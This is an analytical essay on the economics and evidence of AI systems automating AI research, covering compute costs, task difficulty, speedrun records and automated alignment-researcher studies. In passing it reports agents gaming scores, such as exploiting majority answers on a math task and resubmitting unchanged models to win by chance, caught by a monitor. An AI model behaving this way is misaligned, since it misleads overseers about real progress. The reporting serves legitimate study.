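Some companies already run more agents than they have researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. An agent may do much more or much less than a person in that time, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI had gained three extra researchers for each one it employed.

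### Compute that could earn money elsewhere

OpenAI says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so more inference for its own researchers leaves less for customers.

In the coding example, each attempt cost $900 in inference. Suppose the chips and electricity cost the developer only $400, and the other $500 is the profit it would make by selling that inference. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, a successful result costs ($400 + $100) / 0.5 = $1,000, half of what the researcher would cost. If a customer is waiting to buy the inference, the developer gives up $900 in revenue per attempt, so a successful result costs $2,000 and the system only breaks even.

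This is a problem for the idea that a system could be worth its price only for AI research. If customers are queuing to pay $900, the system is evidently not too expensive for their work. But the developer loses few sales by keeping the system to itself if it is too expensive for nearly everyone else. The developer could still use the same chips to serve a smaller, cheaper model, or rent them out. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. The real cost of using the chips for research is what the developer could earn from the best of these alternatives, whatever the list price of the expensive system.

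Different research uses also compete for chips. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, the model it released the following month. OpenAI reports that, over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers quickly found other uses for most of the freed compute. An hour of AI labour can therefore displace a useful experiment even when no customer needs the chips, which limits how much AI labour is worth buying.

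### The case for broad automation

The strongest objection to premise 2 is that a developer with a capable AI system would do better to sell it for ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* begins with how little research and development (R&D) has contributed to American economic growth. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded R&D accounted for around 0.2 percentage points of that, and Epoch AI's estimate for public research brings the total to around 0.4 points, or about a fifth. Investment in equipment, buildings and other capital accounted for about half of the growth.

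A 1 percent increase in labour across the US economy raises output by about 0.6 percent, which Epoch AI puts at roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Automating the work on which the economy spends the most would therefore create the most economic value. Epoch AI considers whether its figures understate the importance of research. But even if R&D explained all the productivity growth that more labour and capital can't account for, by the estimates it cites, R&D would still have only half the effect of labour.

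A company has less reason to use AI for research because other firms capture most of the benefit. Researchers also need many different abilities. Epoch AI reviewed 14 of a medical scientist's tasks and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. By the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could do most other jobs too. Epoch AI therefore expects AI companies to make more money from ordinary office work than from models that help researchers in fields such as biology and medicine.

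One reply is that research has a different value to a single developer than to society. The growth figures give the average return to R&D across all industries, but a developer with a $50 billion compute bill doesn't face the average return. If it finds a way to use 1 percent less compute, its own costs fall immediately. A rival that copies the method a year later doesn't undo that saving, although competition may then force both companies to pass some of their savings on to customers.

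Ordinary automation also creates more value for society than its developer captures. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots. The value to users was well above what the companies earned from them. A developer that automates office work also leaves much of the benefit to others, so spillovers from research are not enough to make research the worse choice.

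The reply doesn't prove that research earns more, because the developer could still run a cheap model on the same chips and sell it to offices. The better use depends on how much money an additional chip would bring in from each activity, which the national averages don't measure. A company could make most of its money from ordinary customers and still earn more by using its next thousand chips for research, or the reverse.

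The cost of the system is a more direct answer to Epoch AI, whose argument is about AI that can take over ordinary labour. AI can do that on a large scale only if it is cheaper than the people it replaces. At $500 an hour, the system can't compete for work that costs $50, however much of that work the economy contains. Until the price falls enough to open up that market, the best use of this system can differ from the most valuable use of AI overall.

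The point about abilities is harder to dismiss. Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who mostly work on computers, because many of a medical scientist's tasks involve handling samples or toxic materials. But AI researchers also have to manage long projects and work with colleagues, and Epoch AI includes both among the abilities full automation would require. The system might therefore take over only part of a researcher's work.

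### What developers choose

In 2024 OpenAI put far more compute into developing models than into serving them. Press reports used by Epoch AI put its spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the second figure spread over several years, compared with $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute rest on projections in the press and are quite uncertain. Investors paid for much of this compute, so the spending reflects what OpenAI and its backers expected from future models more than what research was already earning.

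OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D compute to run experiments at different scales, generate artificial training data, and do basic research and other development work, and the rest for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. A developer that spends nine dollars on such exploration for every dollar on the final run must place a high value on better methods. But in 2024 this money paid for experiments that people had mostly designed, so it is weak evidence of the value of AI labour.

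Evidence on AI labour itself comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It also said that internal token use by agents had grown about 22-fold. It gave neither the starting nor the final share of compute, but a share can't exceed 100 percent, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. If it started at 0.05 percent, for example, it ended at 5 percent.

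Cunningham and colleagues use a rule from economics to estimate the benefit of more AI labour from its share of research spending. A company that gets the most research for its money spends on each input until the last dollar spent on any of them brings the same benefit. If such a company spends 5 percent of its research budget on AI labour, 1 percent more AI labour should increase its total research effort by about 0.05 percent. Companies make mistakes, so the share reflects what the company believes about the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI labour still took a small share of research spending compared with salaries and experiments, even after the 100-fold rise.

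According to OpenAI, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices customers pay. The top tenth were each using more than $7,000. A researcher who costs $500 an hour costs $4,000 for an eight-hour day, so OpenAI was spending more on AI labour for each of its heaviest users than such a researcher would cost. List prices overstate what OpenAI paid if it had spare chips, but they are closer to the true cost if customers would have bought the same inference.

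Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily use rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the sudden increase began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led researchers to spend more on AI in total, as one would expect if it could do work that earlier models couldn't. But researchers don't pay for the tokens themselves, and some of the extra use may have been worth less than it cost. OpenAI says that such figures do not on their own measure research progress.

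Other departments at OpenAI also use far more AI than before. OpenAI reports that median use among active users in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Use grew fastest in research, which fits premise 2, but growth rates don't show which department gets the most value from each dollar. The increases elsewhere show that staff outside research also found the company's agents worth using. OpenAI's experience is therefore evidence that AI research attracts a lot of AI labour, but it isn't an example of a system too expensive for everything else.

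## Whether AI research is a narrow, well-defined task

The $500-an-hour system costs the same whether it does an hour of a researcher's work or an hour of an office worker's. This assumes that office work is not much easier for the system than research. If it were, as it is for people, an hour of office work would take far less computation, and the developer could give the easiest jobs to a smaller model. If the system's costs fell in line with wages, office work would cost about $50 an hour, and the system would become cost-competitive at both jobs at the same time. Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty because they also depend on scarcity. Still, premise 2 holds only if the system is much better at AI research than at most other work, relative to the people who do each.

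### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe a system built for one task. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, can only play Go. AI researchers have also built single-purpose tools for their own work, such as programs that search for good neural network designs and settings.

"Narrow" can also describe a general model with uneven abilities, which people in the field call "jagged". *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the example of AI that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law and loses at tic-tac-toe.

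Finally, a general model may be used in only one place. Claude Mythos Preview looked narrow from outside Anthropic because the company restricted access to it, but its abilities were not limited to AI research.

The argument depends on AI being better at some tasks than others. A system built only for research would also fit the argument, but the agents that AI companies now use for research run on general language models. The argument is meant to explain why AI would be used only for AI research, so that limited use can't also count as evidence for it.

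Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capability by what an ability is useful for, so one model can have both kinds in different amounts. Choosing a promising research question counts as a narrow capability because it helps to improve algorithms, even though it is one of the least well-defined tasks in the field.

### The parts of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and call them quite subjective. They split a task in two if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They also split tasks more finely where people disagree about how much "taste" is needed for work such as deciding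 whether to scale up a new training recipe.

The two properties of a task that matter most for premise 2 are how clearly someone can state its goal and how much it costs to check a result. The table sorts six parts of AI research roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Part of AI research | How clear the goal is | What it takes to check a result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising kernels and systems | Clear: the same results in less time | Automatic tests, often within minutes |
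| Tuning settings, such as the learning rate | Clear: the lowest error for a given amount of compute | A small training run, then a larger one to confirm |
| Running experiments | Clear, once someone has designed the experiment | Little for crashes, but a researcher's time for the interpretation |
| Building training environments | Partly clear: teach the model a skill it lacks | A training run, plus tests that other skills have not suffered |
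| Designing architectures | Fairly clear: more capability from the same compute | Many training runs, some of them large |
| Choosing questions | Unclear | Months of work, often without a definite answer |

Even kernel and systems work can go wrong if the stated goal leaves something out. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which covers AI agents that do research on data systems, gives the example of a program that is fast but loses updates, which a test of speed alone would reward. The paper proposes that people write a formal specification and that the agent produce a computer-checkable proof that its program meets it. Unlike ordinary tests, such a proof covers every possible run of the program. But an expert still has to write a specification that leaves nothing out.

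The goal of architecture design is easy to state, but a design that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a convincing test is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with running models efficiently, or with getting more out of a finished model, than with designing architectures.

A company can automate a task without knowing how to do it. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), earlier kinds of automation required people to set out the task in detail, whereas AI can take over a task if it costs less than a human and people can check the outcome cheaply enough. For example, a mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the AI found it.

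A cheap check doesn't tell anyone what to aim for, however. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts this into a simple model, in which ν is the novelty of a task and v, between 0 and 1, is how far a program can check the result. If checking is cheap, the human effort per unit of work is

ν × (1 − αv)

where α is the rate at which the AI corrects itself. With ν = 0.5, v = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the effort drops from 0.5 to 0.3. It still grows in proportion to the size of the task, because someone has to decide what the new part of the work should achieve. If a program can't check the result, people have to check it as well as specify it, and the paper puts frontier research in this group. The model is a way of organising the problem, and its authors' conclusion follows from their assumptions, not from measurements of real projects.

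Companies' use of agents roughly follows the order of the table. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by Epoch AI's categories and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text they produced. Plans are short, so that share understates how often researchers ask agents for advice on direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws on public sources and similarly finds that companies have handed most of the execution of AI research to agents, while people still set its higher-level direction.

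### The case for specialisation

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball describes AI research as largely optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. He considers much of this work to be software engineering. He asks readers to accept these claims so that he can discuss their implications. His essay therefore explains the case for specialisation but adds little evidence for it.

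Software is also unusually good material for training AI. Reed points out that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice, but for programming it contains the work itself. A model that learns to predict the text of a program is therefore learning to write programs. AI developers also use their own coding tools heavily, so they can see where the tools fail and collect data on those failures.

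Automatic scoring also makes reinforcement learning easier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software adjusts the model to favour whatever led to a high score. A developer can therefore train a model directly on tasks such as making code faster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that scaling up current methods might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but not in other practical fields, where the right data may be lacking. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

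Some improvements to AI don't take much insight. A 2026 forum post, *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, points out that models often train successfully despite mistakes in the training software, so an AI that finds and fixes these mistakes could speed up training. It also suggests that AI could build tools that show researchers more clearly what happens during training. These tools make useful changes easier to spot, which partly compensates for weak research judgement.

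Researchers expected this pattern. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. But there is far more evidence on engineering than on coming up with ideas. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), current tests of AI on research mostly cover tasks related to software engineering. High scores on these tests could lead people to judge progress by whatever is easiest to measure, which Epoch AI warns against.

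Suppose that the $500-an-hour system excels at every research task a program can score but cannot choose a research question. A researcher who also costs $500 an hour spends 40 hours on a typical project: 24 on scored tasks, such as optimising code and tuning settings, and 16 on choosing the question and judging the results. The labour costs $20,000. If the system does the scored tasks in the same 24 hours, it costs $12,000 and the researcher costs $8,000, so the total doesn't change. But the researcher can now complete two and a half projects in the time one used to take, as long as there are enough chips for the extra experiments. A company short of good researchers might pay for that. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a system that can't choose questions, provided people choose them.

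The same system would also be useful outside AI research, for mathematics and commercial programming that a program can score. The important distinction is between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check, and AI research includes both. Ordinary software companies would still have little use for the system at first, because an engineer paid $120 an hour is cheaper. They could use it once its price fell below that.

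### Lambert's claim that AI is broad

Nathan Lambert, who has helped to develop open language models, argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in April 2025 that current AI isn't narrow, because it is improving at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few. The systems that have surpassed people by the widest margin, such as AlphaGo, learned in settings that contained only their one task. Lambert wrote that AI research isn't a closed system of this kind. Some parts of it have simple measures, such as a model's error or the amount of text processed during training, but he didn't think these limited progress.

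If abilities rise together, premise 2 is doubtful, because a system good enough for AI research would be good enough for most office work at about the same time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves in "crashing waves", with sudden jumps on small groups of tasks, or like a "rising tide". They found little evidence of crashing waves in more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks from American jobs.

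This supports Lambert, but the results are preliminary and may miss what matters for AI research. The tasks come from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and Epoch AI notes that the closest job there to a frontier AI researcher has only very general tasks, such as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computers. A jump in the ability to write kernels could easily go unnoticed in such a broad category. A rising tide also allows large, lasting differences between tasks, because all of them can improve steadily from different starting points.

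Lambert also objects that the most important research is messy. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes launch large training runs on a hunch. He gives an example from Tülu 3, a project he worked on, in which a small set of artificial data meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that the team could not have reached by steadily raising a score.

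The system in the thought experiment might still have made that discovery. It could train small models on hundreds of datasets and run every available test on each model, which would reveal an unexpected gain in mathematics. But someone would have to decide which datasets were worth trying. Each attempt would also use experimental compute, and a researcher with good intuition would need fewer attempts.

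In a reply to Lambert's post, Ryan Greenblatt, who considers a rapid intelligence explosion likely, accepts that automating coding alone wouldn't be enough for the largest speed-ups. He points out that the AI 2027 scenario, which Lambert was criticising, already assumes that people working without AI would need about five more years to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that automates all AI research. Greenblatt and Lambert therefore disagree mostly about how long it will take to automate the messier research work beyond coding.

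Lambert returned to the subject in 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. By then he expected AI to automate basic model research, including the choice of settings and some decisions about architecture. He now objected that agents do well at optimising one measure at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at anything else. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for good model designs and settings, attracted great excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job. AutoML is only a rough precedent, since its tools couldn't read an error message or rewrite a program.

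### Problems from the real world

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. He argues that AI, like people, gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have no suitable practice problems for most kinds of work. Programmers have left a public record of their code, but there is no comparable record of how people closed investment deals or negotiated with armed groups.

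Reed considers two ways around this. One is to make models learn more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. The other is to simulate the missing work. Researchers would then need a way to check that the simulation was accurate, and in a market much of the relevant information appears only when real customers make choices. Without those customers, an AI that improves itself would get better at its tests without getting better at the work. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

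This argument partly supports premise 2. If ability follows practice, AI should be unusually good at programming and at the parts of research that consist of programming, and premise 2 requires this kind of unevenness. But AI research also includes finding out whether a new model is better. Even for code, Reed says, the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test.

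Some kinds of AI research are much easier than others to do entirely inside a data centre. The system in the thought experiment could reduce the compute needed for training without outside help, because a program can compare the error and compute of two training runs. But it could not tell whether a model had become a better lawyer without realistic legal work and a reliable way to grade it. The company would have to get these from customers or experts, and its researchers would have to decide which skills to pursue.

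Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess and his claim about simulation speculative. He also concedes that a company could, at great expense, rebuild parts of the economy in-house to collect data. His evidence that training on one skill does little for others comes largely from Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single failure in a model. That shows how developers add skills today, but it is weak evidence of how much training on one skill improves others.

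### Whether research judgement is a general skill

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how an employee's work changes with experience. A new employee might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down, and a senior one might decide what the team should build next. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but were still much weaker at choosing goals.

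Choosing goals is probably a general skill. Research leaders, like managers in other fields, have to guess what will be useful in a year's time, compare projects that have no common measure, and abandon the ones that are failing. In a 2007 text that Lambert quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related argument that self-improvement offers no way around the problem of general intelligence, because an AI would benefit from working on itself only once it already had some general intelligence.

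Anthropic gives three replies. First, big new ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, are years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Second, AI may eventually acquire research judgement, as it did the ability to explain jokes. Third, even if it never does, people could spend nearly all their time choosing the direction of research and leave the rest to AI.

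The first reply understates how much judgement the routine work takes, since someone has to decide which of many promising fixes deserves an expensive test. The second is a prediction by Anthropic, which has an interest in its being true, although the company reports early signs that Claude's choices are improving. The third matches the thought experiment. If direction took only 5 percent of the work, one researcher could in principle steer 20 times as many projects. Lambert doubts that people can use so much help. He writes that some researchers can keep 30 or 40 agents busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.

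If the system did learn to choose research questions, and that skill is general, it would no longer be narrow in the way premise 2 requires. It could probably also help decide which products a company should develop or which businesses it should buy. An executive can cost as much per hour as the researcher, so the system could be worth its price for these decisions too. AI research might still be one of its first uses, but it would be much less likely to be the only one.

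## How AI systems have done on AI research tasks

Most tests of AI agents on AI research use tasks that a program can score, because this makes it easy to repeat the tests and compare models. A few recent tests have instead given agents open questions of the kind that researchers spend months on. Agents have beaten people on several of the scored tasks, though often under conditions that favoured the agents. Experts have so far rejected the agents' work on the open questions.

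### Making training code faster

The public history of the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to measure the expenditure horizon, shows what people and agents have each contributed. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records that together made training 31 times faster. A METR researcher, helped by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, classified the records, judging how deep the idea behind each one was and where it came from.

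Shallow ideas include changing a setting or updating a software library, and moderate ones take some expertise to adapt. Deep ideas are new, or borrow from another field in a way that isn't obvious. A breakthrough is a new idea that others adopt widely. One example is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) that developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

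Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Since speed-ups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. When the same ideas are grouped by origin, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented during the speedrun 1.6. An agent that could only apply known techniques might therefore have produced much of this progress if it had been there from the start, although people still had to invent those techniques. It would have less to do now, since only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

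By April 2026 the official history credited four records to AI agents, each together with a person:

- Hiverge sped up distributed training, which spreads the work across several chips, and changed how the model controls its skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers.
- Locus combined several steps in calculating the model's error into one kernel.
- Aster improved the way kernels use memory.
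- Station raised the lowest learning rate used in training and added a phase of training on shorter pieces of text.

METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and all of them imported or adapted existing ideas. But METR points out that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same, so there is no clear sign yet that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. Station also found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The records don't show whether the agents were worth their cost, because the teams behind them haven't disclosed how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the work.

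Anthropic runs a more controlled test on each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

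Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold figure, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It also doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. But every model starts from the same code, so the comparison between models is fair. The later model also did far more than a researcher does in a working day.

Anthropic gives no cost for these runs, but a company could roughly estimate what it could afford to pay from the time a human researcher would need. A researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, which is two doublings, so each doubling takes two to four hours. At the same rate, a 52-fold speed-up, or about 5.7 doublings, would take roughly 11 to 23 hours. If the researcher costs $500 an hour, the AI breaks even at about $5,700 to $11,400 for each successful run. Later doublings are probably harder, which would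 raise these figures, and the researcher may be unable to achieve some of them.

Results on such tasks can vary widely between models. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), Prime Intellect published 153 runs in August 2026 in which 18 models attempted a related NanoGPT contest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap that the contest measured, and its Opus 5 closed 52 to 54 percent. Each model had several runs, which is a strength of the experiment, but this account is second-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

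### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has also tested agents on whole research projects in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model has to learn from those labels. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

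The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(result with weak teacher − weak teacher's own result) / (result with correct answers − weak teacher's own result)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent right if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 65 percent recovers a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

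Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic says this covers both tokens and model training.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours. Their time would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, about as much as the agents cost, and $56,000 at $500 an hour. The agents therefore recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar or smaller sum. But they had advantages, because they could start from the researchers' own code and submit as many answers as they liked for scoring.

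The AI systems also exploited weaknesses in the tests. On a mathematics version of the task, the most common answer to a question was often right, and the systems used this to score well without solving the problem of the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main experiment on a dataset of chat responses, which was harder to exploit.

A more serious limitation is that one of the best methods did not clearly improve Claude Sonnet 4 when Wen and colleagues tried it with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they set up the transfer badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. So far, the $18,000 spent has produced an improvement for small experimental models, but not one that Anthropic could use in its products.

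In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak";
- following instructions hidden in a document or tool output;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support;
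- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they learned.

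A method's score on each benchmark is again the fraction of a gap that it closes, this time between the model's original score and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so the agents had to improve the model on every benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 53 percent under an ordinary mean. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a method failed if it clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

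Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These last two results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than the agents' own scores, which they had spent up to two days trying to raise.

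For comparison, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of the failures. They had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and tested them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

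Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best one. Since scores vary by chance, the highest score is also likely to be somewhat above the method's true performance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for harm to other abilities. That may be due more to the difficulty of getting a training method right on the first try than to the quality of the researchers.

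The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent. But Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, whereas Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours and $960 for the full 48 hours, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The $4 figure excludes the chips for training, but the earlier $22 figure includes them, so the difference between the two doesn't show that agents became cheaper.

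The August agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. But in the April study, agents made much faster progress when each received a different starting direction. The August agents had a literature survey, which may have already given them enough directions. They mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work.

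Chen and colleagues also let a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to an AI company's work than tests on small models are. But the score covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many other kinds of behaviour.

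A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but finding them required other AI systems to read the record of every attempt. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

### Open research questions

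In all the tests so far, people had decided in advance what would count as success. Some developers have tried to go further by submitting AI-written papers to scientific conferences. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, and reviewers scored one above the threshold for acceptance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why such successes are weak evidence. Papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only those that get in. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

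Kirgis and colleagues developed "shadow evaluations" as an alternative. An agent receives the main research question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months thinking about the same question.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The first question was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agent had up to six days for each question, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 for inference, separate credits for renting chips, and full access to the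 web.

The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

The papers' authors nevertheless rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to ones the authors had tried early on, but gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the reviewers, Viet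 Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer in the set-up rejected every draft the two agents wrote, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, though both had the time and money to do so.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team has released the expert reviews and other records so that outsiders can check its judgement. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings.

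Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It took 129 points in its researchers' work with Claude where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

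The comparison favored the models because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test therefore shows that models are getting better at spotting a way out of a mistake, but not that a research team would do better to let a model choose its direction.

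### Whether a larger budget would help

Each agent in the shadow evaluations left most of its $3,000 budget unspent. The trade publication R&D World puts their inference bills at $1,130 and $1,235. The agents could check their spending at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

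Kirgis and colleagues tried the question about tables again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This time, the software restarted the agent if it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It made one clear improvement by finding and using a real dataset whose contents had changed over time. But it spent most of the money switching between ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The resulting paper had many of the same faults.

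The papers were not good whether or not the budget was fully spent, so lack of money was probably not the main problem. An agent that can't tell when an approach has failed will spend a larger budget on more experiments of the same kind. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central weaknesses.

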